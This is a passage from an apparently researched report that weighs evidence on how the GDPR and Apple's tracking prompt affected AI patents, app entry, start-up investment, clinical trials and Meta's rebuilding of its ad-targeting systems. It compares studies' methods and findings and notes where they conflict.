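Other researchers have found a larger fall in AI patents, or no effect. In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) counted 559,962 AI patents at the US patent office from inventors in 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than if they had kept pace with countries with weaker privacy laws. (The 10.8% comes from reading a logarithmic coefficient as a percentage; the exact conversion is 10.2%.) AI publications and the number of AI companies showed a similar pattern.

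Yoon and colleagues count the GDPR's effect from 2011, seven years before the law applied. They argue that inventors began to adapt as soon as the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog, revived the reform of the EU's 1995 privacy rules that year. The patent gap between the two groups of countries opened at about that time, but other events in the following years might also explain it, including Europe's debt crisis and the boom in neural networks, in which American companies invested early and heavily. Yoon and colleagues adjust for economic growth and research spending, and their result holds when they exclude the countries that file the most patents. They also find an effect if they date the law to 2016 or 2018, but this adds little support, because a gap that began in 2011 and persisted would show up with any later starting date too.

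In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) conclude that the GDPR did not suppress innovation. They test this using patents on computer security and cryptography, which help firms protect personal data, rather than AI patents. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, applications to the European Patent Office in these fields grew by 23% from the EU, 47% from the United States and 40% from the rest of the world.

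Tomić and Dragičević stress that the number of European applications never fell. This is weak evidence, because a law could halve the growth rate of a growing field without causing a fall. Their stronger argument is that the law discouraged trivial patents but not valuable ones. When they counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, European growth rose to 71%, compared with 44% for American growth. But this filter measures international teamwork more directly than quality, and European researchers, who live close to many borders, may form such teams for reasons unrelated to the GDPR.

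They count AI patents only to assess the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. That year, European AI patent applications were 98% above their 2016–20 average, and American ones were 79% above theirs. Because the GDPR took effect in the middle of the baseline period, the comparison cannot isolate its effect, but it does make a collapse in European AI research after 2018 very unlikely.

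In *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, Rydfors (2025) compared AI patents from Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those from Canada and Israel. He found no statistically significant change in the total number of patents or in the share from data-saving fields. In *The effect of the GDPR on AI innovation*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, Desmet (2025) studied patents, publications and investment across the EU from 2014 to 2020. Most of the effects she found were negative but not statistically significant, though they were larger and clearer once she accounted for differences in countries' technological capabilities and government.

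| Study | Affected group and comparison | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Applicants more and less exposed to EU markets | 2010–2021 | More data-saving and fewer data-intensive AI patents; fewer AI patents in the EU |
| Yoon and colleagues | EU countries and countries with weaker privacy laws | 2000–2019, effect from 2011 | About 10% fewer AI patents |
| Tomić and Dragičević | The EU, the US and the rest of the world | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | Slower growth in privacy patents, but faster among those from international teams |
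| Rydfors | Three EU countries, with Canada and Israel | 2011–2021 | No significant change in the number or mix of AI patents |
| Desmet | EU countries | 2014–2020 | Negative effects, mostly not significant |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Rydfors used Israel as a country without the GDPR, but Yoon and colleagues excluded it because its privacy law is about as strict as the GDPR. If firms in the comparison group face similar rules, the estimated effect of the GDPR shrinks towards zero. Frey and colleagues instead compare applicants according to their exposure to Europe, so they don't have to choose comparison countries and can count foreign firms that the law covers. But anything else that affected firms selling to Europeans after 2018 could distort their results.

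The theses' samples may also have been too small to detect the change. Suppose three countries together file 1,000 AI patents a year, and 40% of them are data-saving. Chance alone would typically move that share by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, roughly the size of the shift that Frey and colleagues reportedly found among EU applicants. A thesis that finds no significant shift in three countries could therefore have missed a real shift of that size. It does rule out the very large shift that anyone hoping to redirect AI would want to see.

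Yoon and colleagues compare the years before and after 2011, and most of their second period comes before the GDPR applied. Tomić and Dragičević found that the growth of privacy patents followed the cumulative number of EU policy documents on privacy more closely than it followed the GDPR's start date. That could support the idea that inventors prepare for a law years in advance, but a cumulative count can only go up, so it would match almost any technology that was growing over the same years.

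Researchers also count different things as AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) compared four ways of identifying AI patents and found that they gave different results even for the recent trend. Growth had slowed when patents were identified by citations of scientific papers or by the US patent office's machine-learning classifier. It had accelerated when they were identified by keywords or by a mixture of patent categories, keywords and fields of use. Yoon and colleagues used a machine-learning classification with a broad definition that includes AI hardware and planning systems, while Tomić and Dragičević counted only three core categories of AI patents. A law could easily appear to slow AI research under one definition and not under another.

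The choice of patent office can also affect how large Europe's share of AI patents appears. Inventors tend to file where they do business, so Europeans appear in greater numbers at the European Patent Office. In 2025 they filed more AI applications there than applicants from any other region, according to the European Patent Office's *Demand for European patents exceeds 200 000 for first time*. Europe accounts for only a limited share of AI patents worldwide. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found that China filed the most between 2010 and 2023, while American patents had the most influence on later ones, as measured by citations.

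The difference between number and influence also matters for the GDPR studies, which give little information about quality. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their patent count may miss it, and recommend that future studies use citations. A 10% fall would matter much more if firms gave up their most ambitious projects than if they stopped filing patents they would never have used. There is some evidence outside AI that firms became less ambitious. Yoon and colleagues cite Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023), *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, for a shift from radical to incremental innovation after the GDPR. That shift is hard to reconcile with the rise in quality that Tomić and Dragičević report.

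In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of the economic research, Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the topic has received surprisingly little study and that some of the better-known papers have significant flaws. The best-supported finding in the patent evidence is a small shift in method, because it matches both theory and what firms did with their data, but it rests mainly on one study. A modest fall in the number of European AI patents is also plausible, but its size depends heavily on the comparison group, the dates and the definition of AI.

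### What the patents were for

None of these studies sorts AI patents by purpose. Frey and colleagues sort them by how much data a method needs, Rydfors looks at technical subfields, and the others count only total patents. The rise in patents for methods that need less data could therefore have come partly from companies that predict what people will buy.

Researchers could roughly sort the patents by purpose. Patent offices have separate categories for inventions in advertising and in health care, and one of the four methods in *Measuring artificial intelligence* already uses the field of application to identify AI patents. Researchers could then test whether advertising's share of AI patents fell after 2018 among applicants exposed to the GDPR but held steady among the rest. That result would be the first real sign in the patent record that a data rule had moved research away from behavioural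 prediction.

Even that test would miss patents on general methods of ranking or forecasting, which would not appear under advertising even if an ad platform were the main customer. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that many AI innovations never become patents, especially those in software and open-source projects. A platform's click-prediction model is well suited to secrecy because it runs on the company's own servers, where competitors cannot take it apart. The company's experiments on which messages make people buy need not appear in any patent either. Patents may therefore be a poorer guide to research on persuasion than to research on products like camera sensors, which anyone can buy and examine.

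### Fewer clinical trials

There is better evidence on medical research, which the GDPR's supporters did not want to discourage. Researchers rely on detailed patient records, often from several countries, and health data are among the most sensitive the law covers. A company planning a trial in France and Spain with an American partner has to establish that it may share the patients' records and reuse them in later studies.

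*GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study that compared drug companies by how much they had relied on EU trial sites before the GDPR. Companies that had relied more on these sites started fewer trials afterwards, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. They also formed fewer new partnerships but worked slightly more with existing partners. The decline in collaboration was concentrated among younger firms and varied little with company size.

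The pattern of partnerships suggests that part of the GDPR's burden on firms comes from setting up a lawful way to share data. Companies that already have an agreement with each other can adapt it, while a young biotechnology firm has to negotiate each agreement from scratch. This would explain why a firm's age mattered more than its size.

Most clinical trials have little to do with AI, and the study did not compare them with research on advertising. But a data restriction can redirect research away from behavioural prediction only if it spares alternatives such as medicine. A drug trial needs its patients' records, and its researchers may have no cheaper method.

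## New apps and start-ups after the GDPR and Apple's tracking prompt

It is easier to tell what a product is for than what a patent is for. An app's store page shows whether it is a game or a banking app, what it costs and which parts of the phone it requests access to. Researchers can therefore study which kinds of app became rarer after a data rule, as well as how many apps were lost. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between July 2016 and October 2019. Each quarter they recorded which apps were available, roughly how many people had installed them and what data the apps requested.

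### Half as many new apps

Google's app store had about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them over the next year. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the number of new apps fell too, by 47% from about 200,000 per quarter.

The exits mattered less than one might expect from their number, because the apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage. A developer whose app earns 50 euros a year will withdraw it rather than pay a lawyer to check it, and few people will notice.

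The drop in new apps is more serious because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs also kept out apps that would have done well. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that if entry stayed this low, people would eventually lose about 32% of the benefit they get from apps. They assume here that the missing apps are a random selection. If developers are slightly able to predict which apps will succeed, enough to match the figures for successful apps, the loss is 17.5%. Neither estimate includes the value of greater privacy.

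### The GDPR or Google's clean-up

We can't easily tell how much of this the law caused, because there was no unaffected group to compare. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries culturally distant from Europe, including Japan and India, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the law's effects reached far beyond the EU, but we would also expect similar rates if the cause were unrelated to the EU, such as a decision by Google.

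Google did remove many apps in these years. Janßen and colleagues argue that its campaigns against intrusive apps came too early or too late to explain the exits of mid-2018. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that Google also began its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps in 2018. Its store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, much as it had before. Kollnig and Binns also note that Google's store earned less than 18% of its revenue in Europe, so it would be surprising if a European law caused the store to lose a third of its apps.

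Google's purge of apps could explain some of the evidence that the GDPR drove apps out equally well. Among apps that asked for sensitive data, 30% left within a quarter, compared with 16% of the rest. The apps that left had also received fewer updates. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers avoiding the cost of compliance, but according to Kollnig and Binns, Google was removing apps that read sensitive data without a privacy policy, as well as apps that hadn't been updated.

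The purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps. Entry also halved on Apple's store, which Google does not control, and Kollnig and Binns discuss only the total number of apps there. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

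However, entry had begun to fall on both stores before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may have been maturing. The GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but perhaps by much less than half, and Google may have caused most of the exits.

### Fewer apps of both kinds

Janßen and colleagues measured how intrusive apps were by the permissions they requested, such as access to the phone's location, contacts or messages. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards. Weighted by usage, the share fell from 57% to 47%, so the change was larger among popular apps. Across all apps, old and new, the usage-weighted share fell only from 75% to 71%.

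The fall in entry was much larger than this change in the mix. If 200,000 apps entered each quarter before the GDPR, these estimates imply roughly the following:

| New apps per quarter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for sensitive data | 100,000 | 46,000 | down 54% |
| Not asking for it | 100,000 | 59,000 | down 41% |

Even this may overstate how much the law changed the mix of new apps, because they were already becoming less intrusive. When Janßen and colleagues allow for that trend, the fall after the GDPR in the share of new apps asking for sensitive data, such as people's contacts, shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3. On that basis, the number of new apps asking for such data fell by about 50%, but the number of other new apps also fell by about 45%.

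Permissions are also an imperfect measure of behavioural prediction. A hiking app needs the phone's location and may use it only to show the map, while a shopping app can record every product a customer looks at without requesting any permission. Tracking code is a closer measure. It is software from advertising and analytics companies that developers build into their apps to report what users do. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found that the amount of tracking code in them had changed little and that a few large companies still did most of the tracking.

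Developers did have a financial reason to change. In the German survey, 38% of those who relied on ads and almost all of those who sold data to other companies said their revenue had fallen. Many may have accepted the lower revenue because they had no better way to make money.

### New apps after Apple's prompt

Apple's tracking prompt is easier to study because it applied to only one of the two main app stores. PPC Land cites an estimate that the prompt cut the share of American users whom apps could track from 73% to 18%. Facebook had warned that developers would have to charge for their apps or offer fewer good free ones.

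Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, compared Apple's and Google's app stores over the 18 months around April 2021. Relative to Google's store, entry on Apple's fell by about 16% and exits rose by about 7%. The share of apps updated in a given month fell by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 7%.

Cheyre and colleagues consider an effect trivial if it is small compared with the usual variation between apps or categories. The sharp fall in entry just after the prompt arrived was not trivial by this standard, but entry recovered within weeks. This suggests that developers delayed their launches while they adapted. Apps launched after the prompt received slightly more ratings in their first month than earlier apps had.

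Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* also compares Apple's store with Google's, but gives a different picture of entry. According to PPC Land, a version published in July 2026 shows that the average number of new apps per month on Apple's store fell by 9% between 2020 and 2021, the year of the prompt, from 39,300 to 35,900. On Google's store it fell by 21%, from 114,800 to 90,200, and the decline began earlier.

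The studies used different databases and periods, and Kesler's 2021 average includes nearly four months before the prompt. Their disagreement also shows how much the result depends on Google's store, where the number of new apps was changing for unrelated reasons. Neither study suggests that developers abandoned Apple.

Apple's tracking prompt made it harder for some apps to find users. Li and Tsai (2025), in *Mobile Apps and Targeted Advertising*, found that new downloads fell by 4% on average. Most of the decline came from large apps that had relied on other companies' data to find users, and from developers without first-party data.

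### Few developers replaced ads with payments

If advertising had become much less profitable, more developers should have started charging. Kesler followed 583,834 apps on Apple's store from February to December 2021 and compared them with 901,182 on Google's. PPC Land reports that the prompt raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.07 percentage points, from 11%, and the share offering in-app purchases, such as extra game levels, by 0.10 points, from 22%. The figure for in-app purchases is less reliable because the two stores were already diverging before the prompt.

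The effect was larger among apps that tracked users, as expected if the prompt caused it. Even among those apps, though, in-app purchases rose by only about 0.75 percentage points. The change in upfront pricing did not last, and by 2025 the share of surviving apps that charged an upfront price had fallen to 10.4%, below its level before the prompt. In-app purchases had risen to 27%, but PPC Land attributes this to a general move towards subscriptions.

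Cheyre and colleagues looked for the same change in the software that developers build into their apps. The average app in their data contained about 1.1 components for showing ads, and the prompt reduced this by 0.09, or roughly 9%. The number of components for taking payments rose by about 2%. Their data mostly cover popular apps, and the most popular ones changed more than the rest, so the average app in the store may have changed even less.

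Developers could also have shown more ads to make up for worse targeting. Kesler checked about 600,000 user reviews from 2021 and found no increase in one-star reviews that mentioned ads. Most apps apparently kept much the same business model, even though their ads had become less valuable.

### More data about an app's own users

The prompt did change which data apps collected. According to Cheyre and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Konrad Kollnig and others, it stopped apps from collecting the advertising identifier when users refused tracking. But apps were starting to collect other details of the phone, which can be enough to fingerprint it or at least to assign its owner to a group of similar people.

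Kesler also found a move towards first-party data. Apple requires developers on its store to declare what data they collect. Among apps that survived until 2025, the share that declared collecting data linked to an identified user rose from 10% to 24%, according to PPC Land. Apps launched after the prompt were more likely to collect such data than older ones. Contact details such as names and email addresses accounted for the increase.

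Some of this rise probably reflects better reporting. Only a minority of apps had filed a declaration in 2021, compared with 85% in 2025, so many apps may have been collecting the data before they declared it. The difference between newer and older apps in 2025 is stronger evidence, because most apps had filed a declaration by then. But newer apps also tend to offer more accounts and subscriptions, which require an email address whether or not a phone allows tracking.

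Even a large move from ads to payments would not necessarily have reduced behavioural prediction. A developer that sells extra lives in a game makes more money if it can predict which players will buy them, and it can learn this from its own records.

### Start-ups and new products

Many start-ups depend on investors long before they have customers, so a data rule that deters investors can stop a product before it is built. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture capital investment in young companies. Martin and von Grafenstein report that in these studies, the number of deals per month in the EU fell by 22–25% after the GDPR, relative to earlier trends and to the United States, and the average deal shrank by up to 34%. Total investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so these figures estimate a shortfall against what European start-ups would otherwise have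 received.

American investors were responsible for most of the decline, which was largest for young companies and those that rely heavily on data. Data-reliant companies include both advertising start-ups and companies that detect cancer in medical records, so the decline could, but need not, reflect the change in purpose that advocates of data restrictions want. To tell whether money moved from one purpose to another, researchers would have to compare investment in the two.

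Blind and colleagues also studied established firms, using 2011 to 2020 data on 6,190 firms from an annual survey of the same German companies. In the 2019 survey, managers reported whether data protection law had affected their firm's innovation. Of the firms in the later years of the study, 36% had reported an effect, and most of these described the law as an obstacle. Blind and colleagues compared the firms that reported an effect with similar ones that reported none.

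After the GDPR, the affected firms' share of sales from incremental innovations (products new to the firm but already on the market) rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical innovations, which no competitor had yet offered, fell by 0.9 points, a large drop given that they made up only about 2% of these firms' sales. Total sales from new products did not change significantly.

Blind and colleagues think the law forced firms to reorganise their data, which helped them improve existing products but left less time and money for new ones. Alternatively, Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that a firm might rebuild its customer app to comply with the law and report it as a new product, even if customers see no improvement.

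The comparison also depends on managers' judgement of whether the law affected them, and a manager whose ambitious project had just failed may have been quicker to blame the law. This is less of a worry because the two groups had followed similar trends before 2018. The survey does not separate radical innovations by purpose, so a new way to target ads counts the same as a new hearing aid.

### A critical review of the evidence

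Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find that the GDPR had at most modest effects on innovation, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". They accept Kollnig and Binns's criticism of the app study and dispute Demirer and colleagues' finding that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about a fifth. They argue that the law regulates computing with personal data as well as storing it, so there is no reason to assume that it made storage more expensive relative to computing. They also find it implausible that manufacturers cut their storage the most, since software firms use more personal data. They suggest that the AI boom in the United States could explain much of the gap between American and European cloud use.

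The point about manufacturers is strong. The legal argument is weaker, because securing stored data and handling deletion requests costs a firm money even if it never runs a calculation on the data.

Despite these doubts, Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the law's net effect on innovation is negative. They rely partly on surveys by Bitkom, a German association of digital companies. In 2019, 14% of responding firms said the GDPR had caused innovation projects to fail or stopped them from starting. Every year since 2020, between 56% and 100% have said so. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the effects took time to appear, but such a large jump may also reflect who answered or how Bitkom asked the question. In a separate 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35% of firms said the law had complicated innovation, 40% saw no effect and fewer than 5% said it had helped.

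The studies that measure innovation directly mostly find small effects, and their coverage ends around 2021. A moderate negative effect is therefore plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of its current size.

Martin and von Grafenstein also compare the law's effects on different fields. They conclude that personalised advertising suffered relatively little, because the industry adapted quickly and regulators tolerated practices of doubtful legality. Online tracking fell sharply in May 2018 and then largely recovered. On European news sites, for example, the number of tracking cookies from other companies fell from about 87 per visitor to 32, then rose to 58. Martin and von Grafenstein call it "deeply ironic, even perverse" that university and medical research may instead be among the fields hit hardest, because health data have extra protection and public institutions avoid legal risks.

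The evidence on medical research consists mostly of case studies and researchers' complaints, so the comparison is uncertain. But it is consistent with the evidence on apps, where the GDPR seems to have shrunk the market without making it much less reliant on behavioural data. A hospital that wants to share scans with another hospital may give up, whereas an ad company has lawyers, consent banners and a direct financial reason to get its data back.

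## How Meta predicted behaviour with less tracking data

Meta (Facebook until October 2021) had more reason than most companies to find substitutes for the data it lost to Apple's prompt. It had relied on other companies' apps and websites to learn which of its users bought what they had seen advertised. It also had billions of its own users to learn from, and the money for researchers and computers.

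### How much worse the ads became

When a shop sets up a campaign on Facebook or Instagram, it must tell Meta what result it wants. If the shop asks for clicks, Meta shows the ad to people it expects to click, and it can see every click because clicks happen in its own apps. If the shop asks for sales, Meta looks for people likely to buy, and it has to learn from purchases in the shop's app or on the shop's website. ATT therefore removed much of the feedback for sales campaigns but hardly any for click campaigns.

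In *Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising*, Aridor and Che (2024) used this difference to measure the damage. They had weekly records from 2,442 advertisers, mostly small online shops, from September 2020 to October 2022. When an advertiser ran both kinds of campaign, they compared the change in its sales campaigns with the change in its click campaigns. This cancels out differences between advertisers, such as size or industry, and any improvement Meta made to both kinds of campaign.

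They judged the ads by their click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Meta counts clicks the same way before and after the prompt, whereas recorded sales would have fallen even if real sales had not. Before the prompt, about 14 of every 1,000 views led to a click. Afterwards, the sales campaigns lost 5.2 clicks per 1,000 views relative to the click campaigns, a fall of 37%. The gap was still there in October 2022. The published version of the study, Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, gives the same 37%.

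However, the click-through rate of sales campaigns fell by only 7.7% in a simple before-and-after comparison. The two figures come from different sets of advertisers, but together they suggest that click campaigns improved substantially over the same months. Meta's predictions may have been getting better wherever it still had the data.

Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured the value of the purchase data with a randomised experiment on Meta's platform. For one week in autumn 2021, they randomly assigned 5% of the audience of each of 70,909 sales campaigns to one group and another 5% to a second. In the first group, Meta showed the ads to people it expected to buy, as usual. In the second, it showed them to people it expected to click. A random tenth of each group saw none of the campaign's ads, so the researchers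 could measure how many people would have bought the product anyway.

Removing the purchase data raised the median cost of winning an extra customer by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, so $1,000 of advertising won about 20 extra customers instead of 26. About 90% of the campaigns would have done worse without the data, and small advertisers lost more than large ones.

The experiment removed only the label column. Meta's models still used other off-platform data to describe people, and losing all of it would probably have had a larger effect. But the experiment gave Meta no time to adapt, and Wernerfelt and colleagues say they did not account for research into new targeting methods. Aridor and colleagues argued in a June 2024 draft that the experiment therefore probably overstates the effect of Apple's rule. Two of the four researchers who ran the experiment worked for Meta at the time. The company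 could check their paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its results.

### Lost sales and the move to Google

Worse targeting made it harder for shops to find new customers. Aridor and Che used sales records from 222 shops to compare those that had spent an above-average share of their ad budget on Facebook with the rest. After allowing for changes in ad spending, orders from new customers fell by about 23% at the shops that relied more on Facebook, relative to the others (26% if the logarithmic estimate is read directly as a percentage). Orders from existing customers, whom a shop can reach by email, fell less, and the change was not statistically significant.

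The effect on total revenue is much less certain. The published paper estimates that firms that depended more on Meta lost 8% to 40%, depending on the method, and finds that smaller firms bore most of the loss. The upper end is hard to believe for a typical retailer. The June 2024 draft, which covered 1,801 online retailers and estimated a 39% loss, counted a retailer as dependent on Meta if more than about 1% of its revenue, the median share, came from visitors who arrived through Facebook or Instagram. These retailers got only about 7 or 8% of their revenue this way on average, so losing all of it would not have cut their total revenue by 39%.

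The retailers' records include only the last site a shopper came from, so they don't count people who see an ad on Instagram and type in the shop's address a day later. Meta's true share was therefore larger than they show. *Barred From Stalking Us Across the Internet, Returns for Some Advertisers Plummet*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the final paper, says small firms got about 60% of their traffic from Meta's ads. That figure would make large losses plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the draft.

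*Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2025) studied whole industries, using Meta's data on 1.4 million American advertisers. It calculated the share of each industry's spending on Meta that went to reaching people who later refused tracking. This was 65% for clothing retailers and 31% for e-sports. The tenth of industries with the highest shares cut their ad spending on Meta by about 28% relative to the tenth with the lowest. Their number of business establishments fell by 1%, and their prices rose by 2.9%.

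The fall in ad spending is what we would expect if the ads had become less effective. The price increase is weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing sellers of clothes and baby products with phone companies and religious organisations. The supply problems and inflation of 2021 and 2022 could easily have affected the two groups differently.

Aridor and Che found that some of the money went to Google, whose share of ad spending rose by 4.8 percentage points among Facebook-dependent advertisers relative to the others. TikTok's share did not change significantly. Within Google, the only statistically significant gain was for display ads, which Google places on websites according to people's past behaviour. The estimate for search ads, which respond to what someone has just typed, was positive but too imprecise to rule out no change. Advertisers who left Meta therefore bought at least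 some of their replacement ads from another company that predicts behaviour.

Google was in a good position to offer it because the company can follow people across search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps without anyone else's data. Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, gave a second reason on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022). Apple requires the tracking prompt in apps but not in web browsers, so he believed that search ads could draw on far more data from other companies. He added that Apple earns billions of dollars a year from Google's search ads and so has an incentive to keep this difference. Wehner was not a neutral observer, but Aridor, Hollenbeck and McCarthy's *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency* also warns that privacy rules made by private companies can harm competition.

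### Rebuilding the ad system

On that call, on 2 February 2022, Wehner estimated that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion in revenue that year. That was equal to about 9% of the company's ad revenue for the previous year, which Fortune (2022) put at about $115 billion. Meta's share price fell by a quarter the next day, though slowing user growth and a weak forecast also contributed.

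The $10 billion estimate came from Meta's own model. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Follow Up Call* (2022), Susan Li, then a vice president of finance, said the company had compared what its ads would be worth with its earlier data and with the data it still had. Wehner said the figure could not be precise. Meta had campaigned against the prompt, so it had no reason to choose a low estimate.

Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, told investors that it would take several years to "rebuild our ads optimization systems to drive performance while we're using less data". This is a clear description of data-saving research. She divided the problem into measuring what ads achieve and choosing who should see them.

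Meta introduced a tool called Aggregated Event Measurement, which estimates purchases by people who refuse tracking. Suppose 1,000 iPhone users click on the running-shoe ad. Meta can follow 200 of them and sees that 10 buy the shoes. If the other 800 buy at the same rate, they account for another 40 sales, and Meta reports 50 instead of 10. Advertisers call the 40 estimated sales modelled conversions. A serious model also has to allow for the fact that people who refuse tracking may shop differently.

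The 40 modelled sales help the shop decide whether the campaign was worth the money. They are less useful for training, because Meta does not know which 40 people bought the shoes. Li described a feedback loop in which poorer measurement of sales makes it harder to target the next ads. Sandberg said the estimates worked better for large campaigns than small ones, and that data now arrived late and in less detail. That is a particular problem before Christmas, when some shops adjust their spending every hour.

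According to Li, Meta had been underreporting sales from iPhone users on the web by around 15%, and it had closed about half of that gap by the end of 2021. She called this a very small part of the overall problem.

To improve targeting, Meta encouraged advertisers to leave more of the work to its automated tools, which it sells as Advantage+. Instead of asking for women aged 25 to 40 who like running, a shop can supply several ads and a budget and let Meta decide who sees which ad. Mobile Dev Memo's *Meta Q3 2022 earnings* (2022), an analyst's commentary, describes four of Meta's reactions to ATT: Advantage+, modelled conversions, shops inside Facebook, and ads that open a chat with the seller. The shops and chat ads move part of the sale into Meta's apps, where the record of it becomes first-party data.

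Meta also looked for other ways to get purchase records. Its Conversions API lets advertisers send Meta data from their own servers about sales on their websites, in their apps and in their physical shops. Apple's rule restricts matching this data to iPhone users, but not to Android users. Some of Meta's recovery may therefore have come from collecting more data rather than from predicting with less.

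Meta claimed its first large improvement in February 2023. According to MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 4Q'22 Earnings Update*, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that advertisers had seen over 20% more conversions in the last quarter than a year earlier, at a lower cost per conversion. Marketing Dive reports that he attributed the increase to advances in AI.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Meta counts the conversions itself and estimates many of them with a model, so a better model can raise the total without any extra sales. The comparison is with late 2021, the first holiday season after the prompt, when Meta's measurements were at their worst. Meta also reported that it delivered 23% more ads in the same quarter than a year earlier, at an average price 22% lower. Conversions per ad may therefore not have risen, and cheaper ads alone would have reduced the cost of each sale.

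### Larger models and conversations with a chatbot

Meta was buying far more computing power at the same time. It expected its capital spending to rise from about $19 billion in 2021 to $29–34 billion in 2022. A large part of the increase was for AI that would rank posts and videos as well as ads, according to a call transcript published by MarketBeat. In October 2022, Meta forecast spending of $34–39 billion for 2023 and attributed almost all of the growth to AI capacity.

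In December 2024, Meta described an ad system called Andromeda on its engineering blog. Andromeda handles retrieval, the first step in choosing an ad, which narrows tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand. Slower, more accurate models then rank these. Meta claimed that Andromeda improved recall, the share of suitable ads that survive the first step, by 6%, and raised ad quality by 8% in selected segments.

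In a November 2025 post, Meta described GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which learns from how people respond to both ads and ordinary posts. Meta uses it to teach the smaller models that choose ads in each app. Meta claimed that GEM increased conversions by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed in the second quarter of 2025. These figures, like those for Andromeda, come from Meta's own measurements.

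GEM is only partly a data-saving technology. It helps Meta manage with fewer records from other companies by learning from an enormous number of Meta's own. In February 2022 Zuckerberg was already promising models that could learn from "trillions of examples". ATT made data from other companies scarce, and Meta responded partly by using more of its own data and more computing power.

Meta has since added a new kind of first-party data. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

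A conversation can reveal more than a browsing record. Off-platform data might show that a woman has looked at three pairs of boots, but she might tell Meta's assistant that she is walking in the Pyrenees in May, has wide feet and can spend 150 euros. Because she is talking to Meta's own service, Meta does not need to show Apple's prompt to use what she says in its own apps. The exclusion of Europe suggests that data protection law may restrict this use more than Apple's rule does.

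### Apple's rule or TikTok

Meta might have built much of this without Apple's rule. TikTok was winning over Meta's younger users with a feed that predicts which videos they will watch, and Meta needed similar technology for Reels, its short-video product. Li said that the new AI spending would go towards ranking posts and videos as well as ads. Zuckerberg said that investments in AI had routinely paid off better than the company expected, which was a reason to invest more whatever Apple did. In October 2022, Meta (2022) listed a weak economy, growing competition and the loss of ad data as separate problems. Its total spending on AI is therefore weak evidence of the effect of any one of them.

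The individual projects are more informative. Modelled conversions estimate purchases that Apple's prompt had hidden. Meta would have had much less use for them if it had kept receiving sales data from iPhones, and they don't help it compete with TikTok for teenagers, so they are the best evidence that the rule itself changed Meta's methods. A model that recommends videos by strangers is a response to TikTok. Andromeda and GEM are much harder to attribute because they arrived more than three years after the prompt, during a boom in large AI models of every kind.

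Google lost less data than Meta, yet in November 2021 it launched Performance Max, which, like Advantage+, automates the choice of where ads appear. Meta's Advantage+ shopping campaigns followed in 2022. Automation was probably spreading through the industry anyway, and Apple's rule may only have made Meta adopt it sooner.

Sandberg's and Zuckerberg's explanations also deserve some caution, because in February 2022 they had disappointing results to explain and Apple was convenient to blame. But investors had little reason to care whether new ad systems used less data, as long as the systems made money. So Sandberg's account of a rebuilding programme that would take years is more believable than the exact figure given for the loss.

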